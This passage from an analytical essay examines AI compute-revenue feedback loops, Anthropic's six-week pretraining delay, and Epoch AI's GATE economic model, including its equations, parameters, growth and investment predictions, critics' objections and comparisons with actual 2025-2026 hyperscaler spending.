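The top row has no loop because compute has no effect on revenue there. For any e below 1, the loop makes growth faster, but growth still settles at a constant rate. If chips stopped improving, adoption stopped spreading and k stayed the same, compute would level off.

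At e = 1, each round is as large as the one before, and the growth rate no longer settles. It keeps rising as long as H, k or A does. Above 1, growth in the stock of compute raises the growth rate by itself, once purchases exceed retirements. In the equation, compute then becomes infinite in a finite time. In reality, limits on factories, power and customers' budgets would push e down long before that.

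The equations don't include construction delays. When e is below 1, a fixed delay between spending and working chips lowers the amount of compute at any moment but doesn't change the steady growth rate. The delay also makes the loop respond more slowly, so a jump in sales in 2026 might not fully show up as compute until 2028.

### Nobody knows e

If a lab doubled its compute and sold twice as many tokens at the same price, e would be 1. If it had to halve the price to sell them, e would be 0. Better models raise e because customers will pay more for them, while competition lowers it.

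Published figures cannot settle the value of e, as OpenAI's record shows. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, its compute grew about 17-fold and its annualized revenue about tenfold. That would put e at 0.8 if nothing else had affected sales, but ChatGPT was also spreading to new users. If that and other improvements would have raised revenue at a rate of 0.40 a year without more compute, e was only 0.5; at 0.10 a year, it was 0.7. Anthropic's revenue has grown so much faster than its compute that attributing all the growth to compute puts e well above 1, which probably reflects Claude Code's popularity more than the effect of compute.

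Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into steps that researchers could measure separately, from compute to capability and from capability to revenue. Given their estimate of the first step, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise revenue by about 17% for e to reach 1 through better models alone. They found little direct evidence on the second step. Labs' budgets depend heavily on what investors expect, so even a clear link between capability and spending might reflect investors' optimism more than sales.

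In their framework, the revenue loop does not have to reach the threshold by itself. If AI also speeds up AI research, the effects of the two loops add together and could produce acceleration even if each loop would fade alone.

A good estimate of e would need cases in which a lab's compute changed for reasons unrelated to demand. One example would be a data center that opened six months late because its grid connection was delayed, if the lab published its sales before and after.

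### Limits on spending and on revenue

Compute can grow faster than the steady rate for a while if k, the compute spending per dollar of revenue, rises. In the example with 3.7-fold growth, raising k by 30% a year would lift growth to 6.3-fold. If k then fell by 20% a year because investors wanted their money back, growth would drop to 2.4-fold.

The generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, according to an Exponential View estimate that You and Bye cite. Capital expenditure on AI of around $600 billion would put k at more than 3, although some of that money buys chips that select advertisements or do other work outside generative AI. Investors can accept a high k while they expect sales to catch up, but they cannot let it rise forever, because each increase takes a larger share of the world's savings and requires a larger jump in revenue to earn a return.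 Anthropic's ratio has fallen steeply since early 2025.

The size of the world economy also limits how far AI revenue can grow. You and Bye start from the roughly $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together in August 2026, about a thousandth of the world economy. If that tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in a little over two years, $10 trillion in a little over four, and the size of today's world economy after six to seven. Revenue would take about six and a half years to reach that size in the case with 2.9-fold revenue growth, and about fifteen in the slower case.

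You and Bye stress that this is not a forecast, but it does limit the possibilities. Either AI revenue growth slows within those six or seven years, or AI transforms the economy so much that today's output is no longer the right comparison. Growth would become hard to sustain well before then, because AI companies would soon have to take sales from other industries or create new output. After less than four years of tripling, the two labs' revenue would equal the amount the world economy now grows in a year.

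### Anthropic's delay

In the equations, a lab turns its compute into a better model and sells it as soon as it can, but real labs can choose to wait. On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In the passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the delay is meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). He adds that no incident prompted the decision.

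Amodei also said that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Holding back a release postpones the income from a model that already exists, whereas delaying pretraining postpones the better model itself.

The cost is hard to estimate, but we can roughly estimate the most a six-week delay would cost. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its third-quarter pace of 47% a quarter, and that growth depended entirely on new models, the delay would leave revenue about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been. The loss would probably be smaller, since existing customers have been finding more uses for the models they already have. Pausing releases could cost more, because a pause has no fixed end date.

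Anthropic can still use its chips during the delay. If it divides its research compute roughly as OpenAI did in 2024, final training runs take only about a tenth of it. Anthropic was also recently buying short-term compute at high prices, so it can use spare chips to serve customers. Its leases and orders continue, so the delay has little immediate effect on how much compute the world builds.

Competitors may limit the effect on the industry. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is long enough for some customers to move to a rival, whose loop would then run faster. He argues that responsible choices can also spread, because companies compete for staff and customers who value such choices. The same essay also proposes legislation that would set the pace for every frontier developer, including limits on how fast AI systems may improve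 themselves.

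## How the GATE model is built

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) models the whole world economy and calculates how much it would be worth spending on AI each year. A two-equation model of the loop leaves out most of the economy, and its user has to choose how much companies spend on compute per dollar of revenue. "Endogenous" means that GATE's own equations determine investment and progress in AI. Epoch AI released the model in March 2025, with a website where users can change the settings and rerun it. Ege Erdil started the project and built the early prototype. The other main contributors were Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett.

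GATE is an integrated assessment model, which combines models from different fields so that the results of each feed into the others. Climate economists use such models to connect economic growth, emissions, warming and climate damage. GATE has three modules that form a feedback loop. Investment adds to effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, which show what would follow from a set of assumptions. It considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers.

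### From dollars to effective compute

The AI development module starts with the stock of physical compute, Q, in operations a year. Multiplying it by software efficiency, S, gives effective compute, C:

C = Q × S

S equals 1 at the start of 2025. Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of operations per year that a dollar of chips buys. It starts at 10¹⁸, roughly what an H100 provides at a price of $30,000 to $40,000.

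Research improves hardware and software by the same equation. X stands for either H or S, and g is its yearly growth rate:

g = θ × X^(−φ) × B^λ × (log Xmax − log X) / (log Xmax − log X0)

| Symbol | Meaning | Hardware default | Software default |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | Growth rate of efficiency at the start | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
| X0 | Starting efficiency | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Xmax | Highest possible efficiency | 10²³ | 10,000 |
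| B | Research budget at the start | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| λ | How strongly growth responds to the budget | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| λ/φ | Returns to research (φ measures how fast ideas get harder to find) | 5.2 | 1.25 |
| θ | A constant that makes the equation match the starting growth rate | – | – |

Doubling the research budget makes efficiency grow only 10% faster, because 2^0.14 is 1.10, so software growth would rise from 70% a year to 77%. Doubling the growth rate would take about 140 times the budget. Epoch AI got the exponent of 0.14 by multiplying two rough estimates. Data on the chess program Stockfish suggest an exponent of 0.4 for extra research labor, and a factor of 0.35 accounts for bigger budgets driving up the price of research.

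The exponent φ slows progress as efficiency rises, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Ignoring the ceiling, if budgets grow in step with efficiency, progress speeds up when λ/φ is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Epoch AI's documentation gives a ratio of 1.25 for software. But its technical paper uses a λ of 0.14 and a φ of 0.32, a ratio of 0.44, so the two documents differ on whether software progress would speed up or slow down.

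The last fraction in the equation falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches its ceiling. With the default ceiling of 10,000, software is halfway there in orders of magnitude when S reaches 100, and the fraction then halves software's growth rate. Epoch AI calls the ceiling "highly speculative", and the documentation allows anything from 100 to 10¹². If efficiency grew tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 for the pace of software progress, it would reach the default ceiling in four years. GATE starts with much slower progress, partly because Epoch AI expects software to improve more slowly at automating every task than at particular benchmarks.

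Buying chips also becomes more expensive the faster the stock expands. If the economy adds compute equal to a share n of the existing stock in a year, it pays

cost = Q / (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × n)^χ − 1)

Without this friction it would pay n × Q / H. The adjustment time, a, is two years, about as long as a chip factory takes to build. The exponent χ is 4, which makes costs climb steeply. Chips also wear out at a rate δ of 30% a year, a figure from the Titan supercomputer, whose graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. The stock therefore changes by

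dQ/dt = (n − δ) × Q

The table applies both formulas at the default settings.

| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock | Yearly growth rate of the stock after wear | Average cost of new compute, compared with no friction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | –20% | 1.3× |
| 30% | 0% | 2.3× |
| 50% | 20% | 3.8× |
| 100% | 70% | 10× |
| 200% | 170% | 39× |

Actual chip prices suggest that this penalty is too steep. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. In GATE, expanding that fast would make new compute cost about 18 times as much as it would without friction. Yet Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that buyers paid about $15,000 per H100-equivalent, less than half the price on which GATE's starting value is based. The price was this low partly because TSMC could shift capacity from phone makers to AI companies. The penalty may be more realistic for a much larger expansion, which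 would need many new factories.

GATE also limits usable compute to 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year because of the heat that chips give off. Reaching that limit would take more than six quadrillion H100s, so it has no practical effect for a long time. Until then, effective compute grows at a rate of

gS + n − δ

where gS is the growth rate of software efficiency. As in Shulman's argument, better software helps at once and better hardware only with later purchases. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, knew of no earlier economic model that made this distinction.

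### Training and inference share the same chips

GATE splits each year's effective compute between training and inference. It treats training as one continuous run that starts at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about the size of the run that produced Google's Gemini Ultra. Assuming a single run is unrealistic but makes little difference, because when training grows exponentially, the latest additions make up most of the total.

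Extra inference can partly replace training, as when a model reasons for longer before it answers. In GATE, inference can rise by a factor of up to ι. The maximum increase has the same effect on capability as multiplying training by ι^(1/m). By default ι is 100,000 and m is 2, so a model can do tasks that would otherwise need about 316 times as much training. The extra inference is expensive, so the economy uses it only on tasks worth the cost.

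### From compute to automated tasks

The automation module converts training compute into the share of the world's tasks that AI is able to do:

f = f0 + (1 − f0) × (log c − log c0) / (log T − log c0)

Here c is the size of the training run multiplied by 316 to allow for extra inference. Three parameters fix the shape of this function. Below a threshold, c0, the share of tasks AI can do stays at its starting value, f0. Above a second threshold, T, AI can do every task.

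- **Training needed for full automation (T):** about 3 × 10³⁶ operations. Epoch AI took this from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which made estimates from the human brain and from evolution. The permitted range runs from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.
- **Starting share of automated tasks (f0):** 10%.
- **FLOP gap:** 55%. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) The starting training run is 10.8 orders of magnitude below T, and automation spreads over the last 55% of that distance, or 5.9 orders of magnitude. That puts c0 at about 3.6 × 10³⁰ operations.

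| Largest training run (effective operations) | With extra inference (c) | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ (start of 2025) | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 10% |
| 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 3.6 × 10³⁰ | 10% |
| 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10³¹ | 24% |
| 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10³² | 39% |
| 10³¹ | 3.2 × 10³³ | 55% |
| 10³² | 3.2 × 10³⁴ | 70% |
| 10³⁴ | 3.2 × 10³⁶ | 100% |

In GATE, training compute, adjusted for software improvements, must first grow about 230-fold before AI can automate any more tasks. That would take about 2.7 years if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, as it has since 2010, and software improved 1.7-fold a year. After that, each tenfold increase raises the share of tasks AI can automate by about 15 percentage points.

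This function is the weakest part of the model. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin complain that Epoch AI simply assumes its shape. Both wanted less detail on how money becomes compute and more on how compute replaces work. Benzell also says he has no idea where the 10% comes from, but the technical paper gives indirect evidence for it. By the 2000s, the world was spending about 0.1% of its output on compute, which in GATE's equations corresponds to 10% of tasks. A study of automation between 1987 and 2017 also found a change of about 10% in the tasks that people do.

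Once AI can do a task in GATE, the number of "digital workers" doing it depends on the available compute. GATE calculates this number by dividing the inference compute devoted to the task by the compute needed to match one person for a year. That requirement ranges from 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. An H100 performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year. With 2025 software, one H100 could match about 30 million people on the easiest task and 1,000 on a task halfway along the logarithmic scale, but matching one person on the hardest task would take about 30 H100s.

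These are the lowest amounts of compute, and they apply only when training has fully caught up with the task. If training is ten times too small, inference takes 100 times as much compute. With a training run of 10³¹ operations, for example, AI can do the halfway task, but matching one person takes about 25 H100s. With about 160 times more training, a single H100 can match 1,000 people. Golub questions this part of the model because providers usually charge the most per token for their largest models. He suggests that a larger model might still need less compute per task if it solves problems more directly, and asks Epoch AI to spell out the argument.

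### From tasks to output

The production module combines work with ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is world output, which starts at $110 trillion a year, and K is the capital stock, which starts at $450 trillion. A is a constant for the general level of technology. W is the combined work of people and AI. Users can add a factor in fixed supply, such as land, but the default leaves it out.

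Ordinary capital is much easier to expand than compute. Adding 10% to it in a year costs 5% more than it would without friction, compared with 34% more for compute. Ordinary capital also lasts longer, wearing out at 6.5% a year.

W depends on the work done on each task, w, in this way:

W = (average of w^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter, ρ, is –0.65 by default. That corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so plentiful work on one task makes up only partly for scarce work on another. Even if AI labor were free and unlimited on every automated task, the remaining tasks would hold back output. The table shows this by comparing each case with an economy where people do everything.

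| Share of tasks automated | Combined work if displaced workers cannot switch tasks | Combined work if they all switch | Output if they all switch and capital stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7× | 2.5× | 1.8× |
| 50% | 2.9× | 5.8× | 3.1× |
| 90% | 35× | 345× | 45× |

Economists call this drag the Baumol effect. With half of all tasks automated, output could at most triple until the economy built more capital, however many chips it had. The drag disappears at full automation. The economy can then produce more of both W and K, and doubling both doubles output, so growth no longer depends on the number of people.

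Epoch AI based its value of –0.65 on estimates that put the elasticity of substitution between 0.45 and 0.87. Those estimates come from a review of studies on replacing labor with capital in the United States, not on replacing one task with another. GATE also uses the same value for every pair of tasks. Benzell points out that this requires a single number for trimming hedges and driving a bus, and says he would not know how to begin estimating it. Another problem is that automating a task may save little labor if people would not otherwise have done it. Software now does most of the work of producing the podcast's transcript, for example, but without the software Benzell and Fradkin would probably have no transcript.

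Golub worries most that the model keeps ρ constant. An AI system that helps experienced staff today might later supervise or replace them, and he thinks this could alter many of the model's predictions. Epoch AI acknowledges that the relationship between human and AI work will probably change over time.

### A planner in place of companies

A single decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, controls the whole economy in GATE. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training and inference. The aim is to make this total as large as possible:

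∫ e^(−(β − gL) × t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

In this formula, c is consumption per person and t is time in years. The discount rate, β, is 5% a year, and population growth, gL, is 0.25%. The parameter η, set at 1.45, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption per person doubles, one more dollar is worth 37% as much as before.

Suppose consumption per person will double over the next ten years anyway. The planner will then give up a dollar today only if it brings back at least $4.50 in ten years, a return of about 15% a year. Investment in AI can return that much if automation eventually produces enough output.

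The equations have no exact solution, so a computer searches for an approximate one. It starts with a guess, makes small changes that raise the total, and repeats. The search covers 160 years with five independent choices in each, or 800 numbers, but the simulation reports only the first 80 years.

The planner knows how automation will unfold and can use all of the world's output. The only limit on spending is

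consumption + all investment ≤ Y

The planner can therefore invest in AI before AI earns anything. For example, it could immediately start a project that would produce nothing for six years and then an enormous amount. To do the same, a lab would need lenders or shareholders who shared its expectations and could wait six years. The lab would also want to know how much of the benefit it could charge customers for, whereas the planner counts the whole benefit, whoever receives it.

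GATE also has no competing firms and no prices, wages or interest rates. A real company with few competitors might hold back supply to keep prices high, or time a release to hurt a rival. Epoch AI left such behavior out to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work, and lists this as one of the model's main limitations.

Golub notes that, apart from the spillovers of research, the planner's choices would match those of a real economy if markets were complete, meaning that people could trade claims on every possible future. The markets that financed AI in 2026 were far from complete, as the guarantees behind Anthropic's chip loans showed.

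The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who also reviewed GATE, thought it was better than earlier models of AI takeoff at representing how automation earns money that pays for chip factories. GATE tracks the resources involved, but it cannot show a lab running out of cash, so it describes how the revenue loop might work with perfect financing.

### Research that only money can speed up

In GATE, research progress depends on how much money is spent on research. The model does not separately include the automation of research by AI, so better AI helps research only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more.

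GATE also leaves out compute for experiments, since all compute in the model goes either to training or to serving the economy. The initial software budget of $5 billion is an estimate of salaries for 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly outside its final training runs.

Epoch AI responds that a budget can pay for human or AI work, and that users can change λ to reflect this. If bigger budgets didn't drive up the price of research, λ would be 0.4, and doubling the budget would speed up progress by 32% instead of 10%. But λ stays the same throughout a simulation. Users can assume that research is easy to expand from the start, but they can't model the central claim about research automation, which is that research becomes easier to expand as AI improves.

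The default settings therefore almost rule out a software intelligence explosion. To raise growth from the starting rate of 70% a year to tenfold, the planner would need at least 5,000 times the initial budget, or about $25 trillion a year, even without a ceiling. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) says that software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year.

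AI does not speed up other research either, because A never changes. Epoch AI warns that this may make GATE's growth estimates too low. If AI could improve technology in general, then at many settings output would rise toward infinity in a finite time, and the planner's problem would become very hard to solve.

### Three optional brakes

GATE has three add-ons that can slow its simulated economy. Potlogea and Ho explain that the add-ons are off by default because Epoch AI wanted to see what the basic model predicted before pushing it toward more cautious results.

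One add-on makes the planner undervalue research, as a company might if competitors could copy its discoveries. The planner divides each research budget by a "wedge", set at 8 by default, before estimating what the research will achieve. Because λ is 0.14, this lowers expected efficiency growth by only a quarter. According to the technical paper, the planner chooses a plan using these low estimates and never revises it, even when research turns out better than expected. The documentation describes a version in which research also actually becomes less productive.

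Another add-on keeps workers in their old tasks after AI takes those tasks over, as in the second column of the table on combined work. By default, they move freely to the remaining tasks. When AI can do half of all tasks, the add-on halves the most that people and AI can achieve together. Neither extreme is realistic, since many displaced workers would find new work after a delay.

The last add-on makes the planner uncertain about how much AI can automate. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, the planner sees a 50% chance that automation will stop at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will reach all of them. Once automation passes the halfway point, the planner rules out the lowest outcome. The other two chances then become 60% and 40% under the technical paper's equation, though the documentation's example gives 55% and 45%. The planner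 invests less while uncertain, because spending on chips would bring a poor return if automation stopped early.

In every simulation, however, automation eventually reaches the highest level the planner thought possible. The planner can therefore be too pessimistic about automation but never too optimistic, so GATE cannot represent a boom in which investors pay for automation that never happens.

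## What GATE predicts, and why real investment is far lower

At its default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, compared with about 3% a year in the recent past. Potlogea and Ho, who helped build the model, call this "far too aggressive to be plausible", but they take the general pattern more seriously. In the simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks. It passes 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, once AI can do 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had not expected such fast growth so long before full automation.

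GATE's planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. That is 125 times the $200 billion that Epoch AI estimates large companies spent on compute in 2024. GATE's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 depends on this investment. Nobody invested that much in 2025, so the forecast is not a reason to expect 23% growth in the real world. If training compute and software instead improved at their recent pace, AI would reach 30% of tasks only in early 2029, according to GATE's formulas.

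### Why growth takes off so early

In GATE, the tasks that still need human work slow growth only a little when automation begins. Suppose AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to doing 30%, with plenty of chips for all of them, and the displaced workers move to other tasks. Under GATE's production formula, output then rises by 51%, even if the economy adds no buildings or machines. If this happens over two years, output grows by 23% a year.

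The table shows how this result changes if tasks are harder to substitute for one another, or if displaced workers cannot move. The lower row uses the most restrictive value GATE allows for the substitution parameter, ρ.

| Rise in output when automation goes from 10% to 30% | Displaced workers switch tasks | Displaced workers cannot switch |
|---|---|---|
| Default (ρ = –0.65) | 51% | 29% |
| Most restrictive (ρ = –5) | 22% | 3% |

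Potlogea and Ho report that much stricter bottlenecks usually do not prevent a large acceleration. In the first column, output still rises 22% over two years, or about 10% a year, even at ρ = –5, because the workers whom AI replaces add to output elsewhere. If those workers also cannot move, almost all of the growth disappears. Potlogea and Ho did not test this combination, because they left ρ at its default when they tested GATE's optional brakes together.

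Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried other GATE settings on their podcast, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Fradkin reduced the "FLOP gap", the range of training compute over which automation spreads, from 55% to 40%. Under GATE's formulas, this means automation needs about 40 times as much training compute before it begins to spread. The change delayed the surge in growth by only a year, to 2028. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the website allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030.

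When Epoch AI launched the model, it presented this as a finding, calling such outcomes "surprisingly hard to avoid" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Not Feeling the AGI*, 2025). Benzell concluded instead that a useful model should allow for a future without a takeoff. He has a point, because GATE assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task. Users can cap automation below 100%, but according to Epoch AI's documentation, growth before full automation looks similar as long as the cap is high.

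### What the brakes change

Potlogea and Ho turned on all three of GATE's optional settings that slow growth at once. The planner undervalued research by a factor of ten and assigned a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers could not change tasks. With these settings, the economy grew 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

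The brakes have less effect on investment. Undervaluing research barely changes the planner's initial spending. Adding uncertainty reduces it from 24% of output to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion.

The first result is less surprising than it looks, because this brake applies only to research on chips and software. The planner still counts the full benefit of every chip it buys, so the test does not show how far investment would fall if companies captured only part of it.

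Epoch AI leaves the brakes off by default to avoid biasing the model toward cautious predictions, but this choice also affects the results. Which brakes belong in the model depends on evidence about the real economy, and critics have suggested several that GATE lacks.

### Robots, slow adoption and demand

In GATE, software can replace a worker at any task, from accounting to mining. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI would probably need robots and other equipment for much of this work, and cites the planner's enormous initial spending as one unrealistic result of this simplification.

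Benzell and Fradkin both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their estimates. Benzell argued that even if AI able to do all non-physical work arrived the next day, growth that fast would require it to take over all remote work within two years. Remote work is perhaps a quarter of all work, and AI could do it without new equipment. The rest would need new machines, and Fradkin compared building the robots to replacing the world's cars with electric ones, which is still far from finished.

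Companies also take time to reorganize around a new technology. Fradkin cited research on the "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on new processes and training, and the benefits show up in measured output only years later. GATE has no such delay between AI gaining an ability and the economy using it. Mowshowitz finds very high growth plausible if AI keeps improving and remains under control. But he thinks leaving out regulatory, legal and social obstacles avoids the question of what to expect if there is no takeoff.

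Another objection, from a commenter on *On Not Feeling the AGI*, is that GATE has only one consumer good, which all tasks help to produce. In reality, people want a mix of goods, and spend a smaller share of their income on those that become cheap. The commenter quotes the economist Ben Jones on farming, where a single harvester once gathered 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Farming's share of the American economy has fallen from about half to a few percent, so further progress there adds little to total growth.

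Another commenter replied that the economy needs fast progress only in the sectors that hold it back, and that AI and robots might provide it. The original objection, applied to a farming society, would also have ruled out today's 3% growth. Both commenters are partly right. GATE's bottlenecks between tasks already work much like bottlenecks between goods, because a product that AI cannot make more cheaply has the same effect as a task it cannot do. The objection is strongest for things that people would still want from other people even once AI could provide them, such as live performances.

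### Criticism that GATE is too cautious

Greenblatt thinks GATE makes "fatal assumptions" that in effect ignore AI's ability to work faster or better than people. For instance, he asks whether advanced AI could build chip factories much faster than people can. When he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, which uses optimistic parameter values, he found much slower progress than he considers most likely.

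Potlogea and Ho reply that some critics think GATE predicts too much growth and others too little, so neither side should be very confident. But both sides could be right about different periods. GATE leaves out robots and delays in adoption, so it may overstate growth in its first few years. It also leaves out AI that outperforms people, so it may understate growth later.

Golub's review, which is favorable overall, also raises a problem for the later period. As AI takes over old tasks, it could create new ones for people, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has designed. If new tasks kept appearing, full automation would require automating a growing list of tasks. GATE cannot represent this because its list of tasks is fixed.

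Epoch AI warns that GATE probably makes poor predictions around and after full automation. In the model, training is useful mainly for automating more human tasks, so the planner stops training once every task is automated. A real economy might go on training AI for work that no person can do. The simulations' most extreme growth rates therefore come from the period when the model is least reliable.

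Benzell and Fradkin thought GATE was mainly useful for helping technologists and economists understand each other, because it makes assumptions explicit enough to argue about. That is a fair assessment of the growth forecasts. The investment forecast can be tested more directly, since companies report how much they spend.

### What $25 trillion would buy

Potlogea and Ho attribute the planner's spending to the value of full automation. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI that could do all their work. Bringing full automation forward by even a few months could therefore be worth trillions of dollars.

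The planner also pays a great deal for speed. GATE starts with computing capacity of 10²⁸ operations a year, and its penalty for building too fast is steep. At the default settings, spending $200 billion in a year would add new compute equal to about 1.3 times the existing stock. The planner spends $25 trillion, 125 times as much, but even if all of it went on chips, it would add only about 5.4 times the stock, or about four times what $200 billion would add.

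After allowing for wear, the planner's stock of compute would grow about sixfold in the first year. The real stock roughly tripled in 2025, for a small fraction of the planner's spending. The first-year gap between GATE and reality is therefore far smaller in compute than in dollars. Much of the $25 trillion comes from GATE's penalty for building too fast, which is probably too steep.

### Why companies spend so much less

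Potlogea and Ho offer many possible reasons for the gap and say they cannot identify the main one. The simplest is that companies keep only part of the benefit they create, and a rough calculation suggests this could explain most of the gap. The calculation assumes that all the spending goes on chips and that each extra chip is as valuable as the one before. Because of the steep penalty, the first chips are much cheaper to add than the last ones. Investors who expected to keep only 5% of the benefit would stop at about $460 billion, close to what the largest cloud companies spent in 2025. If uncertainty had already reduced the planner's spending to 15% of output, investors would stop at that same amount if they expected to keep about 7%.

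A five percent share is low but not absurd, because competition between labs pushes prices down and customers keep whatever a model is worth to them beyond its price. In GATE's cost formula, the penalty for expanding also depends on how much the stock of chips grows relative to its size, so chips bought today make it cheaper for everyone to expand next year, including competitors. The planner counts all of this saving, while a single company would count only its own small part.

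Uncertainty probably explains more than the drop from 24% to 15% of output suggests. In that test, the planner still assigned a 50% chance to full automation and knew how much compute it would take. Real investors don't know the odds or the compute required, and many would put the odds much lower. Potlogea and Ho also suggest that investors may dislike risks they cannot quantify, or follow one another.

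Financing limits would prevent anyone from spending the full $25 trillion. Epoch AI puts the world's gross saving at about 27% of output, and at GATE's default settings, replacing worn-out buildings and machines would take nearly all of that saving. An economy that put 24% of its output into AI would have to either consume far less or let much of its other capital wear out. GATE's planner can order this, but companies would have to raise the money by offering investors higher returns, which would make many of their projects unprofitable.

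Financing is a weaker explanation for what companies spent in 2025. Hyperscalers paid for most of their building with their own cash that year and borrowed much more in 2026, so they could have borrowed more in 2025 if they had thought it worthwhile.

Benzell thinks the saving problem could get worse as AI advances. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. Automation would also move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a larger or smaller share of it, and governments can change total saving by running deficits. He suggests letting users set the saving rate directly, which would show how much GATE's results depend on the planner's willingness to wait.

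Slow adoption also reduces the value of investing early. At the 15% yearly return that GATE's planner requires when consumption doubles in ten years, a five-year delay halves the present value of a benefit, which is far too little to explain a 50-fold gap. Expected regulation could explain more of the gap if investors thought governments would keep AI out of whole professions or tax away most of the profits, but in 2025 investors had little evidence of either on that scale.

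Potlogea and Ho concede that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can already see. One obvious possibility is that it leaves out robots, and including them would make automating physical work slower and more expensive. If AI could automate only remote work, it would be worth much less than $50 trillion a year. The cost penalty is another possible problem, because it inflates the dollar figure even if GATE is right about everything else.

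Some of these explanations imply that the world should spend more on AI, while others imply that investors are right and GATE is wrong. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence of underinvestment, to be weighed against the harm AI could do. Golub adds that developers do not bear the risks they impose on others, so slower progress could be better for society, and that companies may overinvest when they expect the winner to take most of the market. Fradkin guesses that underinvestment is the stronger tendency, while Benzell worries about labs duplicating one another's work. On recent trends, if five labs each trained their own model, each would be less than a year behind where they would be if they pooled their compute to train one.

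### The boom of 2026

Spending on data centers has since risen quickly. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January, the four companies had planned to spend at least $640 billion over the year. By October, they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, nearly three times as much as two years before, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Microsoft had cut its plans by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

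Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports forecasts by the market research company TrendForce for nine large American and Chinese cloud companies. The table compares these forecasts with GATE's recommendation for 2025 and with world output of $110 trillion.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of world output | GATE's $25 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $465 billion | 0.4% | 54× |
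| 2026 | $957 billion | 0.9% | 26× |
| 2027 (forecast) | Over $1.5 trillion | 1.4% | 16× |

These totals include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out smaller buyers, but these errors are small compared with the gap between GATE's prediction and actual investment. Higher prices account for part of the increase in spending, so compute is growing less than spending. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) mentions rising component costs.

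Increased spending has halved the gap within a year, but spending would have to keep growing 60% a year until about 2032 to reach even 15% of today's world output. The hyperscalers' cash flow already falls short of their plans for the next few years, so they could not pay for that without enormous new revenue or borrowing. The increase suggests that spending in 2025 was low by the standards investors adopted a year later. It is weak evidence of whether $25 trillion would have been worth spending, because investors can also become too optimistic.

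The timing of real investment fits the revenue loop better than it fits GATE. GATE's planner makes its huge investment at the start, years before automation pays off. Companies have instead raised their spending in steps, as customers bought more AI and lenders became willing to fund the next round.

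## Broad deployment or research automation: the arguments and replies

GATE leaves out the automation of research by AI. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who helped build GATE, argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that this automation matters less than many AI researchers believe. They expect AI to speed up growth mainly by doing ordinary work across the economy, the kind of deployment that drives the revenue loop. Their critics expect AI research to speed up first, inside a few labs, and the wider economy to change afterwards.

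### The value of ordinary work

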